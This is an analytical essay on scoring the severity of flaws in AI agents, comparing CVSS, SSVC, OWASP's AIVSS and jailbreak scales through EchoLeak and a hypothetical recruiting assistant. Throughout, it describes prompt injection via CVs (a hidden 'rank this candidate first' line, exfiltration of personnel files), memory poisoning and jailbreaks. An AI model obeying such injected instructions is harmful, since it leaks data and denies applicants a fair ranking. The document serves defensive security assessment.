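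It is also unclear how to score an attacker's search for wording that works. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw. If trying out different sentences is part of finding the flaw, that effort does not count, but if it is preparation for the attack, Attack Complexity is High.

In version 4.0, Attack Complexity now covers only the effort of evading security measures, such as a filter for injected text, and not the number of attempts. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers conditions that arise from the way the system runs. One of FIRST's examples is a race condition, in which an attack works only if events happen in the right order, so the attacker may have to try several times. A model's random choice of tokens fits Attack Requirements quite well. However, the metric's only values are None and Present, so an attack that works 1 percent of the time can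 get the same score as one that works 60 percent of the time.

User Interaction depends on when the agent reads its mail. If the recruiting assistant opens every application on arrival, the value is None. If it waits until a recruiter asks for a ranking, v3.1 points to Required. The recruiter has done nothing careless, but the metric also covers processes that a user starts. Microsoft and NIST both chose None for EchoLeak. Required would have lowered Microsoft's score to 8.2 and NIST's to 6.5. Version 4.0 offers a better choice between Passive, which covers ordinary acts such as visiting a web page that someone has tampered with, and Active, which covers deliberate ones such as accepting a security warning. Asking for a ranking would be Passive, while approving an outgoing message would be Active.

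Even the route of the attack is debatable. FIRST recommends Local when one component receives malicious data over a network and passes it to another that has the flaw, as when a browser saves a document and an office program opens it. A mail server that passes a CV to an agent does much the same. But FIRST recommends Network when the attack needs a connection to send data out, as EchoLeak does. An analyst following this advice could choose Network for a CV that steals personnel files but Local for a CV that only falsifies a ranking.

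### When the harm is an unfair ranking

Suppose an applicant hides "rank this candidate first" in a CV and the assistant follows the instruction. Nothing leaks and the service keeps running, so the only impact is on Integrity. If the attack comes over the network and needs neither privileges nor user interaction, an analyst who sees the harm as one altered line in a saved list would rate that impact Low, which gives a score of 5.3. An analyst who thinks a false ranking defeats the assistant's purpose would rate it High, which gives 7.5.

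Neither calculation includes the harm to the applicant who lost the interview, because CVSS rates damage to hardware and software components, and FIRST states that users are not components.

CVSS does not cover unfair rankings that no attacker caused. FIRST defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, and nobody has exploited anything if the assistant marks people down for a career break. An analyst who scored it anyway would have to answer None to all three impact questions, and the formula would return 0. Someone reading that 0 in a list of scores could easily conclude that the assistant is harmless.

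Organisations can use the environmental metrics to adjust a score for their own circumstances, which helps a little here. FIRST advises setting the integrity requirement to at least Medium for data used directly in business decisions, and High for personal data. A High requirement raises the score for the falsified ranking from 5.3 to 6.1. Version 4.0 also lets organisations record harm to people, but only major physical injury, so the loss of a job opportunity does not count.

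### Severity and the missing parts of risk

FIRST strengthened its statement that CVSS measures severity, not risk, because people were relying on base scores where they needed a full risk assessment. Some rules encourage this reliance. For example, FIRST notes that merchants who process credit cards must show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. A system with EchoLeak would fail that test under either Microsoft's score or NIST's. But if an organization urgently fixed only Critical flaws, whether it urgently fixed EchoLeak would depend on which of the two scores it used.

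The base score assumes a reasonable worst case, and further metrics are meant to bring it closer to actual conditions. In v3.1, the temporal metrics cover the state of exploit code, the availability of a fix, and confidence in the report. Microsoft also published these for EchoLeak, listing no known exploit code (0.91), an official fix (0.95), and a confirmed report (1).

9.3 × 0.91 × 0.95 × 1 = 8.04, which rounds up to 8.1

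Microsoft's full assessment is therefore High, not Critical. Intruder still shows "critical 9.3" at the top of its page, with NIST's 7.5 further down.

The environmental metrics can account for where an organisation uses a system. Suppose a company uses its recruiting assistant only for internal transfers, on a network closed to outsiders. If a flaw with a base score of 7.5 exposes the personnel files, the company can change Attack Vector to Adjacent and Privileges Required to Low, which reduces the score to 5.7. The adjusted score reflects who can reach the assistant, but not how many of those people would attack it or what they would gain.

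In v4.0, FIRST renamed the temporal group "threat" and reduced it to one metric, the maturity of known exploits. It also asks people to label each score with the metric groups used, so CVSS-B covers only base metrics and CVSS-BTE covers base, threat and environmental metrics. Vendors and the NVD typically publish only the base score, and CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends that organisations add the threat and environmental metrics themselves. However, TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute believe too many organisations judge their own risk by the base score.

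A separate system, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. GCVE lists an estimate of 7.2 percent for EchoLeak in November 2026, higher than for about 94 percent of flaws. Microsoft had already fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so this figure is strange and gives a reason for caution when using such forecasts for hosted agents.

### Arithmetic on ordered categories

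Another objection to CVSS applies to ordinary software as much as to agents. Answers such as None, Low and High are ordinal: they have an order but no measured distance between them. The v3.1 formula nevertheless turns them into numbers and multiplies them. *Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2021) criticises this practice. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) summarises the argument that FIRST neither justifies the individual weights nor explains why it is legitimate to combine them across unrelated metrics. The critics liken the result to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6". For example, adjacent access, low privileges and required user interaction all have a weight of 0.62, though nobody has shown that they make an attack equally difficult.

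A weight can change a flaw's severity band, as EchoLeak shows. If FIRST had set Low impact at 0.10 instead of 0.22, Low would still rank between None and High, but Microsoft's vector would score 8.9 and fall in the High severity band.

In the most detailed reply, which Spring also co-wrote, Mell and colleagues agree that such arithmetic is usually invalid but consider it acceptable if people use the scores only to rank flaws. The formula then needs no theory and only has to reproduce the ranking that experts would give. To test this, they had 12 members of the CVSS committee compare 66 vectors, which together describe 90 percent of the flaws in the NVD. They merged the experts' rankings by vote, then found the scores closest to CVSS's own that fit the merged ranking. The two sets of scores differed by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most.

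This is good evidence that the formula reproduces the committee's opinion, at least for those 66 of the 2,592 possible vectors. It does not show that the committee's opinion matches the harm flaws cause. The experts also worked from completed vectors, so the test did not cover filling in the vector, the step where Microsoft and NIST disagreed. Their scores for EchoLeak differed by 1.8 points, more than four times the largest error that Mell and colleagues found in the formula.

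CVSS v4.0 addresses part of the criticism by replacing most of the arithmetic with expert comparisons. It still counts steps between categories when it adjusts scores within a group. FIRST intends these adjustments to be no larger than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking.

FIRST allows v3.1 scores an "acceptable deviation" of 0.5 points. Mell and colleagues explain that this is the furthest that any of the committee's hand-rated examples fell outside its intended band. *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities*, by CERT/CC, the security group at the Software Engineering Institute, instead treats the figure as ordinary measurement error and concludes that a score of 8.9 is really 60 percent High and 40 percent Critical. That criticism goes too far, because the figure cannot support those percentages.

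### SSVC

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is CERT/CC's alternative to CVSS. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) sets out its second version. An organisation answers a few questions in words and follows a decision tree to an action, without calculating a score. Software makers and their customers use different trees because they have different decisions to make. Current attacks and local circumstances are central to SSVC but optional in CVSS.

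CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded three SSVC values for EchoLeak on 14 June 2025, three days after Microsoft disclosed the flaw.

| Question | CISA's answer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | None | No known attacks and no public working example |
| Automatable | Yes | Attackers could automate every step, from finding targets to exploiting the flaw |
| Technical impact | Total | The attacker gains full control of the flawed system or all the information on it |

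A security team can learn more from these values than from either CVSS score. An attacker could have sent the email to thousands of companies automatically, but there was no sign that anyone had. CISA did not have to settle the argument about Scope, although the "total" value still depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. The attack could expose whatever Copilot had in its current context, which may be all the information in one user's session but only a fraction of a company's documents.

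The record contains no final decision, because each organisation has to add its own circumstances. The recruiting company might use a simple decision tree. If anyone is exploiting a flaw, staff switch off the affected tool the same day. If nobody is exploiting it, but attackers could automate the attack and its impact is total, staff fix it within a week. They fix all other flaws in the next scheduled update. Staff would fix a flaw with EchoLeak's values within a week, whether an analyst had scored it 7.5 or 9.3.

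The company has to keep the answers up to date, since a flaw that nobody is exploiting in June may be under attack by August. In November 2026, GCVE still showed CISA's answers from June 2025. A tree with so few outcomes also produces many ties, so if ten flaws all need fixing within a week, the team still has to decide which to fix first.

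## AIVSS and other severity scales made for AI

CVSS does not measure how freely a system can act, for example, whether it only answers customers or sends mail without supervision. OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to account for this by adding to a flaw's CVSS score. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March.

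OWASP explains the idea with an SQL injection flaw that scores 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email the data to a competitor.

### The ten factors

The analyst rates the agent on ten factors, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column below applies the rubric to the recruiting assistant.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Recruiting assistant |
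|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or test settings | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | Read-only, or no outside access | Reads and writes within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud servers | 0.5 |
| Language | Structured input only | Ordinary language for questions, not actions | Ordinary language drives tools and planning | 1 |
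| Context | Takes no account of its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Acts on broad signals | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict guardrails | Varies widely, with weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Complete, traceable logs | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts one session | Memory carries over between sessions | 1 |
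| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on different roles as it runs | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Belongs to a complex network of agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Cannot change itself | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can alter its tools, or write and run code | 0 |

The factors add up to 5.5. Persistence gets a 1 because the assistant's saved reasons for a ranking can reappear in a later session. Tools is harder to score because the assistant can email any address, so its access isn't tightly limited, but four tools for one job aren't broad access either.

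### From the CVSS score to the final score

The calculation has two steps:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift raises the CVSS score part of the way to 10. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working example, and 0.5 if neither is true. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because a prompt injection is ordinary text that needs no programming, and AI tools can now turn a description of a flaw into a working attack.

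The mitigation factor is 1 if safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong, meaning tested and effective under real conditions. The default is 1. The analyst rounds the result to one decimal place and rates it using the CVSS severity bands.

In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker types malicious instructions into a public agent, and the agent uses its code-generation tools to infect internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4, and the factors add up to 9.0.

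Uplift = (10 − 9.4) × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.52

AIVSS = (9.4 + 0.52) × 1 = 9.92, which rounds to 9.9

CVSS v4.0 gives a score of 8.7 to a vulnerability that lets a line in a CV make a recruiting assistant email personnel files to a stranger. This score assumes that the assistant opens applications on arrival, that the analyst counts the files as part of the assistant's system, and that the attack causes a High loss of confidentiality and no other damage.

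Uplift = (10 − 8.7) × 0.55 × 0.97 = 0.69

AIVSS = (8.7 + 0.69) × 1 = 9.39, which rounds to 9.4

The flaw moves from High to Critical. A CV that only falsifies the ranking scores 6.9 in v4.0 if the analyst rates the damage to integrity as Low, and its score rises to 8.6.

AIVSS accepts only v4.0 scores, because the v3.1 metrics have a different structure. An analyst would therefore have to rescore EchoLeak under v4.0 before using the formula.

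### Why flaws in the same agent score alike

Let k stand for the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier. The score before mitigation is then

10k + (1 − k) × CVSS

The first term depends on the agent and on how far attackers have got, not on how severe the flaw is. For the agent in the tool-misuse example, k is 0.873, so the score is 8.73 + 0.127 × CVSS. This shrinks the ten-point CVSS range to less than 1.3 points. Every flaw with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more is rated Critical, so the score gives a team almost no help in deciding which of this agent's flaws to fix first.

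The recruiting assistant is less capable, and its scores are more spread out. Its k is 0.53, and a flaw needs a CVSS score of 7.8 to be rated Critical.

OWASP's document scores one invented scenario for each of its ten core risks, and the same crowding appears there.

| Band | Scenarios by CVSS | Scenarios by AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 3 | 0 |
| High | 3 | 3 |
| Critical | 3 | 7 |

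OWASP says the uplift can substantially reorder findings, and advises teams to follow the AIVSS ranking instead of the CVSS one. In its own ten examples, however, the order hardly changes. A failure that spreads from agent to agent (CVSS 7.1) moves above an impersonation attack (CVSS 7.4), two scenarios that tied at 9.4 separate slightly, and the other six keep their places.

The uplift matters more when a company compares different agents. A flaw with a CVSS score of 1.8 in the tool-misuse agent rises to 9.0, while one with a CVSS score of 8.9 in a system that scores 0 on all ten factors stays at 8.9. Few security teams would want to fix the first flaw before the second, because it does very little damage, even though it makes sense to look at the more capable agent first.

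AIVSS counts some capabilities twice. CVSS 4.0 already covers damage to other systems, and OWASP tells analysts to include everything the agent can reach through its tools and through other agents when they score that damage. The Tools and Multi-agent factors then raise the score again for the same reach. Two of the worked examples involve prompt injection. The one that gradually skews an online assistant's answers scores 2.1 on CVSS, and the tool-misuse attack scores 9.4. The AIVSS uplift raises these scores to 7.1 and 9.9, which narrows the gap between them.

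The formula also gives points to behavior that CVSS scores 0. In the recruiting assistant, AIVSS gives 5.3 to marking applicants down for a career break, but it would give the same score to a spelling mistake in an interview invitation. The increase therefore doesn't reflect how serious the problem is.

### How the mitigation factor can outweigh the flaw

OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor", but the mitigation factor multiplies the whole score, including the part from CVSS, so the final score can fall below the CVSS score. The tool-misuse example drops from 9.9 to 8.2 with partial mitigation and to 6.6 with strong mitigation, both below its CVSS score of 9.4.

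No flaw with strong mitigation can score above 6.7, so none can leave the Medium band however much damage it does. With partial mitigation the limit is 8.3, which rules out Critical. In a very capable agent, where the scores were already close together, the mitigation factor ends up deciding the band almost alone. These are the results for an agent like the one in the tool-misuse example:

| Mitigation | CVSS 2.0 | CVSS 6.0 | CVSS 9.4 | Band |
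|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or weak | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.9 | Critical |
| Partial | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8.2 | High |
| Strong | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.6 | Medium |

It is reasonable for a score to fall when good safeguards are in place, and one could read the "floor" as applying only before that adjustment. OWASP also requires analysts to show that the safeguards work before using a lower factor. But the score depends heavily on which of the three factors the analyst chooses, so a company under pressure to launch could easily lower its score by overrating its safeguards.

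Multiplying only the uplift by the mitigation factor would preserve the floor, but mitigation would then barely change the score of a severe flaw, because the uplift is small. The tool-misuse example would score 9.8 with strong mitigation and 9.9 with none.

The rules are also unclear about which part of the score should reflect a safeguard. Suppose a recruiter has to approve every ranking before the assistant saves it. An analyst scoring the falsified ranking could count this approval step as a loss of autonomy (a score of 8.3), as partial mitigation (7.1), or as both (6.9). The last two scores are in different severity bands.

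### Bands, decimals and large uplifts

OWASP acknowledges several of these limits. It warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so people should not average them across flaws and should treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical. It also calls the 0.67 for strong mitigation provisional. The designers arrived at the figure through discussion and plan to adjust it as companies report how well their safeguards work.

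The advice about averaging is sound, but the formula doesn't follow the same principle, because it subtracts an ordinal CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the difference by a sum of ordinal ratings. Sophos reports that the creators of EPSS similarly warn against multiplying a CVSS score by the probability of exploitation. Mell and colleagues defended the arithmetic in CVSS by showing that it reproduced experts' rankings of real flaws. AIVSS would need a comparable test, which the ten invented scenarios can't provide.

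Using only the severity bands avoids the false precision of decimal scores. But nearly all of a very capable agent's flaws are Critical, so the team must treat them as equally severe. Small judgements also still matter near the edge of a band. In OWASP's example of a poisoned memory, an employee plants false entries in the database that a public-relations agent draws its answers from. The scenario scores 8.9, which is High, but half a point more on any one factor would make it 9.1, which is Critical.

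A better defence of AIVSS is that an owner can use the uplift to decide what kind of repair to make. OWASP says that when the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, the danger comes mainly from how the company has deployed the agent. The owner should then restrict the agent's tools, shorten its memory or add human oversight, rather than concentrate on patching the flaw. This is good advice for prompt injection, which nobody can fully patch.

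The size of the uplift is a poor guide to when the advice applies, though. The uplift is a share of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so it is large whenever the CVSS score is low. The online assistant with the skewed answers has the largest uplift in the document, 5.0, but its factor sum of 6.5 is the joint lowest of the ten scenarios. A scenario about an agent that directs other agents has the highest factor sum, 9.5, but an uplift of only 0.6. An owner deciding whether to restrict an agent should look at the ten factors instead. OWASP makes reporting them optional, so someone who receives only the final score may never see them.

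Following the advice also lowers the score only slightly. Ending all unsupervised action reduces the recruiting assistant's score for falsified rankings from 8.6 to 8.3, because autonomy is only one of ten equally weighted factors. OWASP publishes a table of the factors that matter most for each kind of risk, such as autonomy, tools and language for tool misuse, but the formula doesn't use it.

### Problems in the worked examples

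AIVSS can score flaws that have no published CVE. OWASP requires only a CVSS v4.0 score, and all ten of its scenarios are hypothetical and have no CVE. The recruiting company could therefore score anything its own testers found, as long as someone there can answer the CVSS questions. Some readers assume that a CVE is required. Spektion, a security vendor, for example, describes the CVSS input as the severity of "the underlying CVE".

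Those questions do not always fit. In one scenario, an attacker uses a faked identity to extort money from a chief executive. The document rates the loss of confidentiality as High, although it is hard to say which software component has the flaw. The ten factors describe the attacker's voice and video tools rather than an agent that the victim's company runs, so the company could not lower the score by restricting anything.

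The scenario with the largest uplift contains a plainer mistake. OWASP sets User Interaction to Active because the attacker has to converse with the assistant, but FIRST's metric measures whether anyone other than the attacker has to take part. If nobody else does, the CVSS score rises from 2.1 to 6.3 and the AIVSS score becomes 8.6. OWASP uses this scenario to show how an agent can turn a Low flaw into a High one, but with the correction the flaw starts at Medium.

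Some of the factor scores also depart from the rubric. An agent that can write and run code should get 1 for self-modification, but the tool-misuse agent, which has tools for both, gets 0.5. The public-relations agent gets 1 on the same factor for looking things up in its database, which does not alter its tools or code. A scenario about missing logs gets 0.5 for persistence because the gaps last until someone repairs them, although the factor concerns the agent's memory. None of these departures changes a final score by much, but they suggest that the rubric is hard to apply, even for the people who wrote it.

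### Expertise and repeated scoring

OWASP expects scorers to know the agent's architecture in detail and to understand both AI security and conventional risk management. It says newcomers to CVSS v4.0 should complete FIRST's transition guidance before scoring. The document describes roles for a security lead, developers, operations staff, a compliance officer, business owners and a chief security officer, as well as a governance board and a separate committee to classify each agent. A mid-sized company with one recruiting assistant is unlikely to have all of these roles and committees.

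The calculation is easier. The assistant's developer knows whether it keeps a memory, how many accounts it uses and whether it works with other agents. Non-determinism and opacity are harder to rate, because the rubric does not define how much variation counts as high or how many gaps make a log partial. A small company could do the scoring but would probably have to guess at some factors.

Repeated scoring is the more serious burden. OWASP asks for a new assessment whenever the owner adds a tool, model, memory store or outside connection, whenever new kinds of attack appear, and at every scheduled risk review. Agents change often, so a company that followed this literally would be reassessing them almost constantly.

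The work required depends on whether the factors describe the agent or the flaw, and the document is inconsistent about this. The rubric describes features of an agent, but OWASP calls the uplift specific to each vulnerability, and the online assistant gets 0 for tools because that attack doesn't involve them. A team with 30 flaws would make 300 factor judgements if it scored each flaw separately, but only ten if it scored the agent once. In the second case, a spreadsheet could recalculate all 30 results after a change to the agent.

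Scoring each flaw separately would let the scores within one agent differ more, because k would no longer be the same for every flaw. Scoring the agent once takes much less work but leaves the scores as crowded together as they are now.

### Versions without the arithmetic

OWASP is also working on a companion to AIVSS based on SSVC, the decision-tree method. It intends people to use the two together, with the tree turning a severity band into an action. CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, a draft tree, asks three questions:

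- Exploitation: is there no known attack, a public example or well-known method, or active exploitation?
- Agentic impact: is the agent a "copilot" under close human oversight, a "specialist" with autonomy in one area, or a "prime mover" that can direct other systems and change its own logic?
- Systemic impact: would a compromise be contained, affect a major business function, or threaten the whole organisation or public safety?

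The 27 combinations of answers lead to four outcomes. Under one combination the organisation can defer the repair, under 7 it makes the repair in the next scheduled update, under 11 it acts before then, and under 8 it acts immediately. Because there is a well-known method for hiding instructions in CVs and the recruiting assistant is a specialist, the draft would have the company fix the leak of personnel files before the next scheduled update, whether it judged the leak significant or critical. A falsified ranking could wait for the scheduled update if the company considered the harm contained.

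CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* addresses repeated scoring by recommending that organisations assess the agent's level for the whole system, and again after major updates, rather than for each reported flaw. The level depends on three questions: how much power the agent has to act, how far its surroundings can change its behaviour, and how predictable it is.

The draft has no question about a flaw's technical severity, which limits its use. The closest is systemic impact, but its definition refers to everything the agent can affect. If a company answers it once for the whole agent, the tree can distinguish flaws only by their state of exploitation, which is no better than the formula does.

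*AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a web tool, keeps the CVSS severity bands but sorts flaws instead of calculating with their scores. A company records whether each of ten AI-specific risks is present in its agent, absent, uncertain or not yet evaluated, then links each flaw to the risks it affects. The tool discards pairings whose risk is absent. It lists those whose risk is present first, then uncertain, then not yet evaluated, and sorts each group by CVSS severity.

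This avoids doubtful arithmetic, but it puts a Low flaw linked to a confirmed risk ahead of a Critical flaw linked to a risk that nobody has evaluated. If the recruiting company had never evaluated tool misuse, the leak of its personnel files could end up near the bottom of the list.

### Scales for jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, for example to get help writing malware. CVSS is poorly suited to jailbreaks because they may not breach anything. The attacker sends a permitted message to a service that is working normally and gets text back. The harm comes later, from what the attacker does with the text.

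Anthropic published a draft scale for such cases when it re-released its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, and opened a scheme through which outside researchers can report jailbreaks. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It rates each one on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools that already exist?
- On how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
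- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find or obtain it?

The ratings add up to a level from 0 to 4. If the answer to the first question is "not at all", scoring stops and the level is 0. Otherwise a high rating on one question can offset a low rating on another, so a jailbreak that gives attackers only slight help can still reach a higher level if it is public and easy to use.

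Adding the ratings is defensible because Anthropic wants each level to be several times more serious than the one below. That makes the scale roughly logarithmic, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them. The first two questions are about how much harm a jailbreak enables, and the last two are about how soon and how widely people will use it, so the sum resembles harm multiplied by likelihood. This works only if each step on each question multiplies the danger by a similar amount, which ratings based on verbal descriptions can't guarantee.

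Under Anthropic's scale, reviewers may raise the calculated severity level but not lower it. They may raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak exposes a serious new flaw in widely used software or if nobody can block the jailbreak soon. AIVSS has a nominal floor, but the analyst can bring a score below it by choosing a different mitigation factor.

The level also depends on the date. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when, the example assumes, nothing else could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output rates 0. A CVSS base score would not change in this way. It makes sense for a measure of what attackers gain to depend on the date, but this means that ratings become outdated as other tools improve.

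0DIN, a programme that pays people to report flaws in AI models, puts more weight on reach in its *Jailbreak Evaluation* scale. Two of the scale's three dimensions are the number of models and vendors a jailbreak affects and how readily an attacker can reuse it for other purposes. Model developers are also moving towards a shared scale. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's questions.

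Jailbreak scales are most useful to companies that build models, because they rate a technique without considering any particular deployment. A hidden line in a CV that makes ten vendors' models follow the applicant's instructions would rate high for reach on 0DIN's scale. The rating would be the same whether the recruiting assistant can email the personnel files or only sort CVs. On Anthropic's scale, "rank this candidate first" would rate 0 because it doesn't give anyone a new ability to attack computers, even if another applicant loses an interview as a result.

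## Studies of how people and models assign the scores

CVSS, AIVSS and the other scales depend on someone's answers to a list of questions. Researchers can check whether different scorers agree, whether the scores distinguish one attack from another, and whether flaws with higher scores do more harm. A scale can pass one of these tests and fail the others. If every analyst gave every flaw a 7, they would agree perfectly, but nobody could use the scores to decide what to fix.

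### Disagreement on ordinary CVSS scores

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS v3.1 users with an average of 6.5 years' experience. Each scored four flaws from written descriptions.

Participants scored the Attack Vector of a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that an attacker triggers with a malformed PDF. FIRST's published examples give it as Local, because the flaw is in a program on the victim's computer. About 60 percent of participants chose Local and 40 percent chose Network. For a flaw in the Chrome browser, where the official answer is Network, the split was about 70 to 30. Finn's coefficient, which is around 0 for random answers and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.21 for Acrobat and 0.33 for Chrome. Analysts face the same choice between Local and Network with a CV emailed to the recruiting assistant.

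Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68 percent of them gave a different severity rating than they had the first time. That figure counts people, so the share of ratings that changed could be lower. If changing one rating out of four was enough for a person to be counted, a 25 percent chance of changing each rating would produce the same figure (1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68).

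The differences in scores had more to do with CVSS itself than with participants' experience or their knowledge of the documentation. Thirty percent of participants had never read the documentation. Although 85 percent considered CVSS inconsistent, 80 percent found it useful.

Wunder and colleagues deliberately picked metrics that experts had already called contentious, so typical disagreement on ordinary software is probably smaller. But they avoided the metrics that depend most on context. Participants complained 67 times that they lacked the context to rate confidentiality, integrity or availability, but only nine times that they lacked it for Scope. The damage a hijacked agent can do depends heavily on its tools and data, so scorers may disagree more about agents than about browsers.

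### Agreement on AIVSS bands

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) found much closer agreement in scoring threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google introduced so that shopping agents can pay on a person's behalf. The paper lists 48 threats, which one rater scored with AIVSS. Eight other people, from universities and companies, then independently scored 25 of them. All eight scored the same five threats. Four of them also scored ten more, and the other four scored a different ten, for 120 ratings in total.

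For each threat, the raters answered the 11 base questions of CVSS v4.0 and rated ten agent factors. Aviv and colleagues calculated the severity bands from the answers rather than having the raters choose them. Of the 120 bands, 111 (92.5 percent) matched the original rater's band.

| Measure | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pairwise agreement | 0.923 | 0.846 to 0.980 | Share of pairs of ratings in the same band, with no allowance for chance |
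| Gwet's AC2 | 0.984 | 0.963 to 1.000 | Allows for chance and gives partial credit for near misses |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.802 | 0.520 to 0.978 | Does the same, but falls much further when most ratings are in one band |

AC2 is higher than exact agreement because it gives near misses most of the credit for a match. If all five bands from None to Critical count, a score one band off gets 15/16 of full credit.

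The gap between AC2 and alpha comes from how each corrects for chance agreement. Suppose 23 of the 25 threats belonged in Medium. Two people who answered Medium every time without reading anything would agree on all 25. Alpha's formula counts most agreement on such lopsided ratings as chance, so even a few disagreements lower it considerably. AC2 is less sensitive to the imbalance. Statisticians disagree about which is fairer, so it makes sense to read the two together.

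Aviv and colleagues had set 0.61 as the minimum for the lower bound of AC2's interval, and the result was well above it. Alpha's interval runs from below 0.61 to nearly 1. The raters clearly agreed often, but 25 threats are too few to show how much of that agreement goes beyond chance.

### How the set-up helped the raters agree

Aviv and colleagues told the raters which system architecture to assume for each threat, so the raters avoided much of the disagreement over boundaries that Microsoft and NIST had about EchoLeak. The architecture can also change the score. Reusing an old payment authorisation scores 6.3 with a single agent and 6.7 with several.

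The rubric settled other answers in advance. It maps each attacker's goal to a type of CVSS impact, so an unauthorised payment, for example, counts as damage to integrity. It also allows points for non-determinism only when a model's decision helps the attack succeed. Each rater first practised on two examples, which the analysis excludes. The practice may have taught the raters to read the rubric in the same way, but its effect is unknown because there was no comparison group without it.

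The width of the bands probably matters more. The study used version 0.5 of AIVSS, which averages the CVSS score and the factor sum instead of raising the CVSS score towards 10. With the study's settings, half a point on one factor changes the result by only 0.24. Two raters could differ by half a point on five of the ten factors, all in the same direction, and both still rate a threat Medium, for example with scores of 5.5 and 6.7.

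Only 8 of the 48 threats reached High in any architecture, so crowding in the upper bands does not explain the result. Crowding would matter in version 0.8. With the same ratings, a threat in which an attacker poisons the agent's context before payment would rise from 7.2 to 9.4, and the reused authorisation from 6.3 to 9.3, making both Critical. Raters using version 0.8 might agree even more often simply because so many threats end up in the top band.

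Repeatability can depend heavily on giving raters the same material. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate the engineering quality of 30 public agents on an eight-level scale. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 ratings stayed the same. When the evidence changed, only 11 of 22 stayed the same. This matters because two companies that assess the same agent separately will rarely start from identical documents.

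The payments study is good evidence that people with a shared description and a detailed rulebook can reach the same band, but it does not show that separate organisations would. Agreement also does not show that the bands are accurate. The reference bands came from one person, and if the rubric underrates a threat, eight people who follow it carefully will all underrate it too.

### Variation across 56 attacks

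Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, investigated whether existing scales distinguish attacks on language models. They took eight published attacks from each of seven classes:

- white-box jailbreaks, which use access to the model's internals
- black-box jailbreaks, which do not
- prompt injection
- evasion, in which small changes to a text make a model misread it
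- model extraction, which pulls out training data or hidden prompts
- model inference, which reveals whether particular data was in the training set
- poisoning, which plants hidden behaviour in a model or its data

Three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity) used four scoring systems to rate all 56 attacks. The systems were CVSS, SSVC, DREAD (which averages five ratings out of 10) and the OWASP Risk Rating (which covers attackers, technical damage and business harm). Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged the answers to each question and reviewed the models' reasoning.

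For the numerical systems, they calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. For CVSS and SSVC, whose answers are categories, they used entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of attacks that received answer i. Entropy is 0 if every attack gets the same answer and 1 if two answers split the attacks evenly.

| System | Little variation | More variation |
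|---|---|---|
| DREAD | Damage: below 10 percent in five of seven classes | Reproducibility: 17.6 percent for white-box jailbreaks |
| CVSS | Attack Vector: Network for 55 of 56 attacks | Attack Complexity: entropy of 0.81 for poisoning |
| OWASP Risk Rating | Attacker's skill: below 10 percent in most classes | Loss of availability: 55.9 percent for white-box jailbreaks |
| SSVC | Exploitation: a public example for 53 of 56 attacks | Technical impact: entropy of 0.54 for poisoning |

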